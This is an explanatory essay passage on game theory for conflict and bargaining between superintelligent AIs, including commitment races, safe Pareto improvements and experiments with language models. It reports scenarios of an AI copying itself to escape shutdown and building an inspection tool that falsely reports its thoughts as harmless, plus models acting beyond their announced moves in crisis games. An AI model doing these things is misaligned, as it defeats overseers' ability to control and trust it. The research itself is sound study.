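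AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) uses the name Consensus-1 for an AI with a different job, enforcing a deal between three other AIs. Two of them, Agent-4 and Deep-2, are unaligned, and the third, Elara-3, is on humanity's side. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter to use on behalf of the United States and its allies. The three design Consensus-1 to enforce an arms control treaty on Earth and, secretly, the division of space. They survive the deal and pursue their own goals, with Consensus-1 as the arbiter. Humanity goes on to settle its share of the galaxies but permanently loses the other three quarters.

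### What the successor would want

A successor needs a goal that both of the original AIs can accept. The standard starting point is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose the two originals and the successor all maximize expected utility and agree about the probabilities. Suppose also that whenever both originals prefer one option to another, so does the successor. Then the successor must maximize a weighted sum of the originals' utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each original's utility counts.

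With a different rule, the successor can choose an option that both originals like less than the alternative. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer build a successor that scores each outcome by the smaller of the two amounts they receive. It can either give each of them 45 units for certain or toss a coin and give all 100 units to the winner. Both originals prefer the coin toss, which gives each an average of 50 units. But the successor scores the sure division at 45 and either result of the coin toss at 0, so it chooses the sure division.

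Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the AIs still have to bargain over them. In 1950, John Nash published one way rational agents might settle on terms, which is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. In the running example, a paperclip maximizer that gets x units gains x − 48. The friendly AI gets 100 − x, so it gains 68 − x.

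| Paperclip maximizer's units | Friendly AI's units | Gains over war | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2 and 18 | 36 |
| 55 | 45 | 7 and 13 | 91 |
| 58 | 42 | 10 and 10 | 100 |
| 60 | 40 | 12 and 8 | 96 |
| 65 | 35 | 17 and 3 | 51 |

The Nash bargaining solution is therefore 58 units for the paperclip maximizer and 42 for the friendly AI. Peace saves 20 units, and each side gets what it expected from war plus half of the saving.

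Nash multiplied the gains because no other rule meets four conditions that he thought reasonable. The result should be Pareto-efficient. It should treat the two sides alike if their situations are alike. It shouldn't depend on the scale we use to measure either side's utility. And it shouldn't change if we remove options that the two sides wouldn't have agreed on.

The Nash solution gives less to a side that is more risk-averse. Suppose the friendly AI's utility is the square root of its units, while the paperclip maximizer's is still linear. The friendly AI now values a 40% chance of 80 units the same as a guaranteed 12.8 units, and the Nash solution gives it about 30.5 units instead of 42. Similarly, in the AI Futures Project scenario, Elara-3 and the United States would probably win an all-out conflict, but Elara-3 accepts a quarter of space because it is risk-averse and wants to avoid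 the deaths a war would cause.

Two AIs don't have to use Nash's rule, though, and if each insists on a different rule that favors itself, they could still fight.

### A weighted sum can leave one side with nothing

Even after the AIs agree on terms, a weighted sum can be a bad way to write them down. Suppose a staple maximizer takes the friendly AI's place, and the successor's goal is 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × staples. Each unit of metal makes either one paperclip or one staple. A paperclip always adds 0.6 to the successor's score and a staple always adds 0.4, so the successor turns all 100 units into paperclips. The staple maximizer expected 32 units from war and gets none. If the weights are equal, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 gets the same score, so the successor has no reason to prefer one.

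The two AIs could avoid this by giving the successor equal weights and an explicit instruction to split the metal 58–42. Or they could have it hold a lottery with a 58% chance of making only paperclips and a 42% chance of making only staples. Since their utilities are linear, both would value this lottery exactly as much as the split. A merger would also prevent the loser from fighting the result, because neither original AI would have any resources left by the time of the draw.

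The problem goes away if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose both AIs' utilities are the square roots of their units, and the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4. The successor now maximizes 0.6√x + 0.4√(100 − x), where x is the number of units it spends on paperclips. It does best when one more unit would add the same amount to its score whether spent on paperclips or staples, which happens when 0.6/√x = 0.4/√(100 − x). Squaring and rearranging gives x/(100 − x) = 2.25, so about 69 units go to paperclips and 31 to staples. Because the shares differ from the weights, the AIs would have to set the weights at about 0.54 and 0.46 to get a 58–42 split.

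### When the two sides expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Andrew Critch dropped this assumption in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), and took the idea further with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). Critch proved that a Pareto-efficient shared machine must evaluate how good a decision is for each party using that party's own beliefs. It must also shift the weights over time toward whichever party better predicted the machine's observations.

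Suppose the paperclip and staple maximizers both have square-root utilities and start with equal weights. They disagree about whether a probe will find water on a distant moon. The paperclip maximizer thinks there is an 80% chance that it will, and the staple maximizer thinks there is a 40% chance. After the probe reports, the successor multiplies each side's weight by the probability that side gave to the actual result:

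| Result | Paperclip maximizer's probability | Staple maximizer's probability | New ratio of weights | Division of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 80% | 40% | 2 to 1 | 80–20 |
| No water | 20% | 60% | 1 to 3 | 10–90 |

With fixed weights, each side would get 50 units whatever the probe found. With shifting weights, the paperclip maximizer expects 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 66 units, and the staple maximizer expects 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 90 = 62. Each side's expected utility also rises, even though the result is less certain. In effect, they are betting against each other on what the probe will find, and each expects to gain.

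Bets like this can leave one side with almost nothing. If the paperclip maximizer gave twice as much probability as its rival to each of ten results in a row, the weights would be 1,024 to 1. With square-root utilities, the staple maximizer would then get about a millionth of the resources. It would have agreed to this beforehand but would badly want to withdraw later, so the arrangement works only if neither side can back out.

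### Fake code, broken handovers and unreadable minds

All of this depends on each side being able to check what it is dealing with. An AI might show its rival one program and run another, and reading the code more carefully wouldn't reveal what the hardware is running. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the AIs solve this with new chips that can run only Consensus-1, but making enough of them takes most of a year. For the first few months, the treaty's enforcers shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and hope that they have missed less than 5% of it. After that, tamper-resistant devices on the servers let auditors confirm that nobody is using them to train AIs, and the datacenters gradually come back online. An AI could also appear honest throughout a merger while keeping a hidden copy of itself elsewhere. Earlier in the same scenario, Agent-4 sends copies of itself to cryptocurrency-mining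 farms before its shutdown in China is complete.

The handover itself could also give one side a reason to attack. In the running example, the paperclip maximizer gets 58 units from the deal, and the winner of a war gets 80. It would rather attack if its chance of winning rose above 58/80, or 72.5%. The friendly AI, with 42 units, would rather attack if its chance rose above 52.5%. So if the handover shifted the odds by more than 12.5 percentage points, perhaps because one side gave up its best weapons first, the other would do better by attacking. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss the same difficulty with step-by-step disarmament. Each side has to verify each step before taking the next, and neither side can ever be better off stopping. Some situations have no such sequence of steps, and it can be very hard to tell whether one exists.

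The biggest problem may be that some minds are too complicated to check. Glass (2026) argues in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that formally verifying an arbitrary program written by an opponent is hopeless in practice. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, analyzing opponents worked so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored the code and played at random. Oesterheld recalled another early tournament in which programs searched each other for particular words, and he thought the winner contained the right words but defected anyway. In *AI 2027*, humans can still read one AI's code but can't understand it. The AI builds them a tool for inspecting its thoughts, which works in every test but falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless.

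A superintelligence would be a much better inspector than those humans, but its rival would also be better at hiding things. In a story by Miller and colleagues, AIs form coalitions, and whenever one gets smarter, its partners worry more that it will find a way to betray them. Their paperclip maximizer can't even be sure of its own goals. It has changed them, but it worries that its earlier self planted a hidden mechanism to change them back and then erased the memory.

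Building a new AI together avoids some of these problems, because the two sides can make it as simple and open as they like. But they also have to be sure that it will have the goals they intended. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen objects that advanced AIs might be reluctant to create successors without strong guarantees about the successors' goals. He also thinks that a large difference in power and the difficulty of negotiating make the deal in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, implausible. In that scenario, the three AIs are only fairly certain that they have built the division of space into Consensus-1's goals.

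The case for binding deals is strongest when AIs of similar ability can fully understand their successor and control the hardware it runs on. It is much weaker if they have to rely on reading each other's existing minds.

### Experiments with language models

Since 2025, researchers have tested how language models behave when they can see each other's strategies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. Newer models would probably do better. But these were short programs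 that weren't written to mislead, and an error rate of 16% would be far too high for an AI deciding whether to give up its weapons.

They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and at each stage the players wrote new programs after seeing their opponent's previous one. The researchers told some players only to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive whenever it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

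The players told to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents. The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they moved toward simple strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. In simulations where the more successful types of player became more common, a Prisoner's Dilemma population could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive type. In a second game, where players on a grid could take coins that belonged to each other, the plain score maximizers took over. Since the players met repeatedly and mostly stopped reading code, much of the cooperation may have come from ordinary reciprocity, which humans can manage too. Reciprocity might not help two superintelligences deciding whether to go to war, because they might get only one chance.

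Glass's experiment used strategies written in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, saw the other player's strategy and then chose whether to split a sum of money equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the dictator would do in all 81 pairings of nine strategies. A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with players that would share with it, scored highest with 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored lowest with 40.4. Two other models agreed with at least 78 of the 81 decisions.

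When Mirror meets a copy of itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, since each copy does whatever the other would do. Löb's theorem implies that two copies of DupocBot will share, but for Mirror the language model simply chose sharing. The model also applied every strategy as written, so no player could show one strategy and follow another.

Other experiments let the models make their own agreements. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated contracts in a game that combined bargaining with moving toward a goal. Some contracts compiled into code, while others were in ordinary language and had to be interpreted. The models could cooperate better with contracts than with ordinary trading. In *CoopEval* (2026), models proposed contracts, or mediators that could act on their behalf, and then voted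 on which to adopt. These experiments suggest that models can find useful terms when something else enforces them. Superintelligences would have to enforce the terms themselves, against a rival as capable as they are.

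## Why rational agents might fight anyway

Even superintelligences that could enforce a deal might never reach one. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, sort the causes of costly conflict between rational agents into four groups:

- Private information: one side knows something that matters, such as its own strength, and can't or won't prove it.
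- Inability to commit: both sides would prefer a deal, but at least one expects the other to break it.
- Miscoordination: the two sides bind themselves to demands that add up to more than there is.
- Conflict-seeking preferences, such as spite.

They believe this list is complete. In a series of posts from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, they conclude that agents could avoid some of these conflicts if they could prove facts about themselves and make credible promises. But those abilities would not prevent miscoordination on their own, and would not help agents that prefer to fight.

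### A rival of unknown strength

Suppose a war would again destroy 20 of the 100 units, but only the friendly AI knows whether it is strong or weak. It would win 80% of the time if strong and 40% if weak. The paperclip maximizer makes one demand, and if the friendly AI refuses, they fight.

War is worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 units to a strong friendly AI and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to a weak one, so a strong one will give up at most 36 units and a weak one as many as 68. If the maximizer demands 36, it gets 36 for certain. If it demands 68, a weak rival agrees but a strong one fights, and the maximizer can expect only 0.2 × 80 = 16 units from that fight. Any demand in between is worse than demanding 68, because a strong rival would still refuse and a weak one would have given more.

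If q is the probability that the friendly AI is strong, demanding 68 has an expected value of 68(1 − q) + 16q, or 68 − 52q. This is more than 36 when q is below 32/52, or about 62%.

| Chance that the friendly AI is strong | Value of demanding 36 | Value of demanding 68 | Chance of war if the maximizer makes the better demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36 | 52.4 | 30% |
| 50% | 36 | 42 | 50% |
| 60% | 36 | 36.8 | 60% |
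| 70% | 36 | 31.6 | 0% |

The maximizer chooses a demand that it knows could start a war, even though neither side is overconfident. Its estimate may be the best anyone could make from the information it has.

A strong friendly AI can't avoid the war just by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement. A weak AI that passed for a strong one would get 64 units instead of 32. Goldstein expects such failures to be especially likely between AIs and humans, because an AI's capabilities are hard to measure and its internal workings hard to interpret.

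Proof would work better than announcements. If a strong AI could prove its strength, it would have reason to do so, and its rival would treat silence as a sign of weakness. Economists call this unraveling, and in many situations the possibility of proof is enough to make all sides disclose what they know. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case where unraveling fails. A country has a hidden weak point in one of two places, and any inspection that showed its strength would also show where the weak point is. Its rival would gain by striking the right place but would lose more by striking the wrong one, so the rival won't attack without an inspection.

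In the hundred-unit example, suppose a maximizer would agree to share the savings from peace equally if it knew it faced a strong rival. The friendly AI would then get 74 units, compared with the 64 it expects from war. But if the inspection also let the maximizer steal 15 units, the friendly AI would end up with 59, so it would do better to refuse the inspection and fight.

Di Giovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a program that reveals its secrets only if the other side's program does the same and carries out the agreed deal. The friendly AI can then prove that it is strong and keep its 74 units, because a program bound to the deal can't use what it has learned about the weak point. If the maximizer submits a program that would exploit the secret, the friendly AI reveals nothing and punishes the maximizer. Di Giovanni and Clifton proved that, with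 conditional disclosure, the folk theorem for programs that read each other extends to agents with secrets. Such programs can sustain efficient deals even where earlier theorems ruled them out because of private information.

They also wrote a version in which the programs simulate each other. It adapts Oesterheld's method of ending the chain of simulations, which leaves this version slightly exploitable.

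All of this requires evidence that nobody can fake and programs that really control what each side does. It also requires an AI to show how it makes decisions without showing what it knows, which is difficult if the same code contains both. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the decision procedure and the knowledge in separate modules. Alternatively, each AI could put a copy of itself in the same sealed box. The copies would read each other completely but report only the decisions and the agreed disclosures. If a copy tried to leak anything else, the box would delete its contents.

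Both sides would have to trust the box, and the copies would have to understand each other. Mutual understanding may be infeasible for neural networks, whose commitments might be implicit in billions of numbers. Di Giovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained AIs could read each other's commitments unless developers had planned for it. They describe their framework as an ideal that no present AI system or human institution meets.

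### Power that is about to shift

Two AIs that know everything about each other could still fight if their relative power is about to change. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. These wars include preventive wars against a rising rival, surprise attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and wars over things, such as strategic territory, that would strengthen their owner in the next dispute.

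Suppose the paperclip maximizer has a 60% chance of winning a war today but only a 20% chance tomorrow, because the friendly AI is about to improve itself. War today is worth 48 units to the maximizer. Tomorrow the friendly AI could expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 units from war, so it would have no reason to leave the maximizer more than 36.

The friendly AI could promise today to split the resources evenly whatever happens. Both would prefer this to war, since the maximizer would get 50 units instead of 48 and the friendly AI 50 instead of 32. But tomorrow the friendly AI would gain by breaking the promise. If nothing stops it, the maximizer does better to attack today.

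If p is the maximizer's chance of winning now and p′ is its chance later, war now is worth 80p units to it, and the most it can expect from waiting is 20 + 80p′. It therefore attacks if it expects its chance to fall by more than 25 percentage points. It might attack even if it isn't certain of the fall. For example, if it expects 58 units from waiting if the friendly AI's upgrade fails and 36 if the upgrade succeeds, attacking is better once the upgrade's chance of success is above about 45%.

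The friendly AI might be able to avoid the war by giving the maximizer resources up front. Suppose the two AIs can use half of the resources today, in a way that nobody can undo, and the maximizer gets all 50 of those units. Tomorrow they bargain over the other 50, and a war would destroy a fifth of them, leaving 40. With a 0.2 chance of winning that war, the maximizer can expect at least 0.2 × 40 = 8 more units, for a total of 58, so it has no reason to attack. The friendly AI gets up to 42 units, which is still better for it than war today.

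Compensating the maximizer in advance doesn't work if the two sides can use only 10 units today. Even if the maximizer gets all 10 and then the best terms it could hope for tomorrow, 32.4 of the remaining 90 units, its total is 42.4. Advance compensation therefore fails when power shifts quickly compared with how fast the two sides can use what they are fighting over.

Superintelligences could easily be in that position. States usually gain on each other over years or decades, but an AI that redesigned itself might go from weaker to much stronger in weeks. Most of the resources at stake might be in distant galaxies that neither side could reach for millions of years. Goldstein likewise argues that rapid and discontinuous increases in AI capabilities are one reason AIs and humans would struggle to make credible bargains.

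The best reply is that superintelligences could bind themselves in ways that states can't. If the friendly AI could commit to the even split, or if the two could complete a merger before the upgrade, the maximizer would have no reason to attack. The friendly AI could also postpone its upgrade until either arrangement was in place. But it would have to convince the maximizer, before the attack began, that it wasn't upgrading in secret.

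### Commitments that clash

Binding commitments can also cause a war. Suppose the odds are again fixed at 60–40, so war is worth 48 units to the paperclip maximizer and 32 to the friendly AI. The maximizer binds itself to accept at least 64 units, which would leave the friendly AI 36, more than it would get from war. The friendly AI binds itself to accept at least 45, which would leave the maximizer 55, also more than it would get from war. Either demand would have succeeded on its own. But together they add up to 109 units when only 100 are available, so the two AIs fight, although both would prefer peace and both know the odds.

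If neither binds itself, suppose they settle on the Nash bargaining solution of 58–42. The possible results, with the maximizer's units first, are:

| | Friendly AI stays flexible | Friendly AI binds itself to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer stays flexible | 58, 42 | 55, 45 |
| Maximizer binds itself to 64 | 64, 36 | 48, 32 (war) |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Each AI does best to bind itself if the other is flexible, and to stay flexible if the other is bound. If they can't see each other's choices in time, they have to guess. The maximizer should bind itself if it thinks the chance that its rival has done so is below about 46%, and the friendly AI should do so if it thinks the chance is below about 43%. If each put the chance at 30%, both would bind themselves and go to war.

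Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this pushes agents to commit as early as possible. He calls agents that choose entirely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and themselves give in to credible threats, however unfair, unless doing so would invite too many further threats. The agent that commits first can therefore control what the other does.

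An AI doesn't have to commit earlier in time to commit "first", because a commitment puts pressure on a rival once the rival learns of it or predicts it. An AI that commits before thinking about its rival avoids this pressure, but it also commits when it knows least. As Kokotajlo puts it, such agents would be better off as a group if they learned more before committing, but each one benefits from committing sooner.

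In his example, two AIs separately decide to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

The two rules can give nearly the same split. In the earlier example of a risk-averse friendly AI, the Nash solution gave it about 30.5 units, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give it about 30.8. If the maximizer has bound itself never to accept less than its Nash share, and the friendly AI never to accept less than its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, they will fight and destroy 20 units over a difference of about a quarter of a unit.

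One objection is that a superintelligence would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo answers that the race pushes agents to commit before they are wise enough to do so. Another objection is that humans rarely carry out ruinous threats. He replies that an AI could make itself keep a terrible promise, which few humans could do, just by altering its code, and that some AIs might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

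The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposed that an AI could resist pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

### Why better commitments may not help

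The maximizer could make a more careful commitment and demand 64 units unless it finds that the friendly AI has already bound itself to an incompatible demand. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) points out that a rival that knows the maximizer will back down has a reason to bind itself to a high demand, so the maximizer may prefer a commitment with no exceptions. In the agenda's example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If it takes time for either to verify what the other has done, both can lock in the demand before they discover the clash.

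More transparency can make this worse. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) notes that aggressive commitments become more credible, and so more attractive, when others can verify them. In the table above, an AI that couldn't bind itself would have to stay flexible, and two such AIs would get 58 and 42. The war in the bottom right corner is possible only because both AIs can commit.

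A softer commitment, which Yudkowsky suggested in 2013, could help. An agent could sometimes accept terms it thinks unfair, but rarely enough that the other side expects less than it would have got from a fair deal. Suppose the friendly AI thinks a fair split gives the maximizer 58 units and itself 42, but the maximizer demands 64. The friendly AI could agree with 60% probability and otherwise fight. The maximizer expects 48 units from a fight, so demanding 64 would get it an average of 0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 48 = 57.6 units, less than if it had asked for 58.

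With this policy, small disagreements about fairness would rarely lead to war. If the maximizer demanded 58.25 units instead of 58, the friendly AI could accept about 97% of the time without rewarding the higher demand. But the policy deters only rivals that predict it. If a maximizer had already committed to demanding 64 units because it expected the friendly AI to give in, there would still be a 40% chance of war.

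### Making failed bargains less destructive

If AIs can't be sure of avoiding a clash, they could try to make it less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, with an oil-rich desert between them. Both want to annex it but fear war if both insist. Each leaves the decision to a representative. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves both countries at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have handled the original dispute.

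The two countries could, for example, tell their representatives to bargain exactly as before but replace any war with a lottery that has the same odds. In the hundred-unit example, the maximizer would still demand 64 units and the friendly AI would still demand 45. When the demands clashed, they would draw lots for all 100 units, which both prefer to a war with the same odds. They would never have to settle the disagreement about fair division that caused the clash.

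Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them a year later. Suppose the maximizer threatens to burn 30 of the friendly AI's units unless the friendly AI hands over 10, and the friendly AI gives in 70% of the time. On average, the friendly AI loses 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 units.

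Before any threat arrives, the friendly AI could build a successor with an extra goal: that nobody carves a certain pattern on a certain dead asteroid. The successor would mind the carving slightly more than losing 30 units. The maximizer can now threaten to carve the asteroid instead. If carving takes no more resources than burning, it has good reason to switch, because the successor is at least as likely to give in. When the successor refuses and the maximizer carries out its threat, the only damage is to an asteroid that nobody needed. On average, the friendly AI's original goal now loses only about 7 units, and the maximizer is no worse off than before.

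The successor has to respond to threats against the asteroid almost exactly as it would to threats against its real interests. If it gave in much less often, the maximizer would go back to burning things, but if it gave in much more often, it would lose more units and attract more threats.

### What safe Pareto improvements leave unsolved

If failure is less damaging, each side has more reason to make high demands. In the table of commitments, replacing the war with a 60–40 lottery changes the result of a clash from 48 and 32 to 60 and 40. Each AI then does better by binding itself, whatever the other does. This does no harm if both honor the lottery. But if one doesn't, they will already have made incompatible demands and will fight a real war.

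An AI might therefore agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if its rival's demands don't depend on that agreement. DiGiovanni considers two versions of this condition, and a rival can meet one without meeting the other. For example, the rival might demand 60% whether or not the first AI participates, but only because it expected the first AI to participate when it chose its demand. Had it known that the first AI would refuse, it would have demanded 50%. Researchers have not settled whether the first AI should participate in this case.

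The two sides also have to choose among many possible improvements. A lottery might favor one side and a simulated war the other, so they would have to bargain over which to use. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. In its example, two AI assistants have to agree on one of three times for their owners to meet. The first time is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both owners get nothing. Each assistant might insist on its owner's favorite time because it expects the other to give in, and then the meeting wouldn't happen.

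A renegotiation program avoids this in three steps:

1. It works out what would happen if both sides used their original programs.
2. If the result would be wasteful, it proposes one or more outcomes that are better for both.
3. If the other side's program proposes the same improvement, both adopt it. If not, both go back to their original programs.

The assistants could use such programs to fall back on the time that is worth 1 to each owner. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, neither side has a reason to refuse a fallback that gives each at least as much as its worst efficient outcome. A player that offers only this much doesn't reward its rival for being stubborn, because the rival gets no more than it would by giving in completely. The researchers also showed that players might not do better than this minimum.

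In the meeting example, the guarantee is worth 1 to each owner. In the hundred-unit example it is worth nothing, because giving all hundred units to paperclips is efficient and leaves the friendly AI with zero, which is less than it expects from war. The guarantee helps only with conflicts that are worse than surrender, which might include a war in which one side has bound itself to set off a doomsday device.

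The proof assumes that both sides choose their programs independently and expect no punishment for offering to renegotiate. It also assumes that each can check how the other's program would have responded to different programs. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda treats all of these assumptions as open to question. It also reports that one of the 2024 algorithms offers its fallback so freely that a rival loses little by bargaining harder. He thinks making the offer conditional would probably fix this.

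Commitments that others can verify only after the fact might be enough for some safe Pareto improvements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies this case and others, including how hard it is to work out whether an improvement exists. It gives efficient methods for some kinds of problem, but others are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

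### Able to fight before they can bargain

Mature superintelligences might eventually solve many of these problems, but an AI might be able to start a war long before then. It might do a lot of damage just by seizing weapons or sabotaging a rival's datacenters, while a reliable deal might require it to verify the rival's code, its hardware and the absence of hidden copies. Clifton and colleagues list this gap between the ability to fight and the ability to make reliable deals as one of the main ways AIs could end up in conflicts that all of them would rather avoid.

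The Center on Long-Term Risk series gives two reasons why the gap might last. Proving things about complex programs may be fundamentally hard, even for very capable AIs. And early in a competition between AIs, being the first to adopt tools for cooperation may be dangerous.

Suppose the friendly AI could open itself to inspection. If the paperclip maximizer did the same, they would make a deal and the friendly AI would get 42 units instead of the 32 it expects from war. If the maximizer only used what it learned to prepare an attack, the friendly AI's chance of winning would fall from 40% to 25%, and it would expect only 20 units from war. It stands to gain 10 units or lose 12, so it should open up only if it thinks the maximizer is at least 55% likely to reciprocate. The maximizer faces a similar choice, so each might wait for the other to go first.

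Early AIs could also make decisions that their wiser successors can't undo. DiGiovanni thinks that AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers will rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had already killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans.

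DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how researchers could test for mistakes such as endorsing a commitment that rules out these improvements. An AI that writes excellent code or proves hard theorems could still be bad at this kind of reasoning, because its training may have included few similar problems.

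### Language models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed recent experiment on how AI systems behave in a standoff. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

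On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and neither could see the other's current choice. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating further. When this happened, the opponent saw only the more extreme action and couldn't tell it was an accident.

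At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 to that level. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

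Several of the problems in this section appeared in the games. The models couldn't rely on each other's announcements, and Claude learned to exploit this. It usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. Threats were also poor deterrents, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. When Claude played itself, each side found the other's threats believable, but they still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

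Time pressure strongly affected how the models played. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, mostly because it held back. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and became much more willing to use nuclear weapons. In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found models reasoning that they had to act before the balance shifted, much as Powell's theory predicts. But at least one of the players had read in the scenario that its opportunity might not come again, so the models may have been following a hint.

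The scoring is a bigger reason for caution. Territory decided the winner, one side's gain was always the other's loss, and on each turn the side that escalated further generally gained territory. A model that offered a concession could expect to lose territory and get nothing in return. The games therefore had no bargaining range like the one in the hundred-unit example, and the models had no way to make a binding agreement. We can infer little from their refusal to compromise about what they would have done if a compromise could have benefited both sides.

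Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models might behave differently from the three tested, which are now out of date. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other details in those scenarios. DiGiovanni's agenda mentions Payne's simulation as a possible setting for testing whether models look for safe Pareto improvements. Researchers would first have to change the scoring, which rules out such improvements by making one side's gain always the other's loss.

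## The strategy-stealing assumption and the theorem behind it

Even if two AIs can avoid a war, many different deals might satisfy both. The strategy-stealing assumption concerns how much each side would get, and its name comes from a proof about board games.

### Why the second player can't win at Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. One tries to connect the top to the bottom with an unbroken path of stones, and the other the left side to the right. Lagarias and Sleator report in *Who Wins Misère Hex?* that Piet Hein invented the game in 1942 and that John Nash, who later developed the Nash bargaining solution, rediscovered it in 1948. When the board is full, exactly one player has a connecting path, so there are no draws.

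Nash showed that the first player can always win. Suppose instead that the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then use it too:

1. She puts her first stone anywhere and ignores it.
2. From then on, she pretends to be the second player and follows the winning strategy.
3. If the strategy's next move is on the hexagon with the ignored stone, she puts a new stone anywhere else and ignores that one instead.
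4. Her extra stone can't hurt her, so she wins.

But the players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy. In a finite game with no draws, luck or hidden information, one player must have a winning strategy, so the first player does.

The proof works only if the game is symmetric, meaning that both players have equivalent moves and goals, and if an extra move never hurts. Chess fails the second condition because players sometimes reach positions where any move worsens their position. Go usually fails the first because the second player gets bonus points to compensate for moving second. In games that can end in a draw, such as tic-tac-toe, the argument shows only that the second player can't force a win.

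The proof also doesn't provide a winning strategy, or even a good first move. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) studies a class of symmetric games, including Hex, in which players take turns claiming items and try to complete a winning set. Although a winning first move is known to exist in these games, finding one is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This result is about the whole class, so Hex itself might be easier.

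They also give a simple way to build an extreme case. Take any game without draws in which nobody knows which side wins, and let the first player choose which side to play. She then has a winning strategy, but to find it she has to work out who wins the original game. Similarly, a friendly AI might have a strategy as good as a paperclip maximizer's and never find it.

### Taylor's theorem

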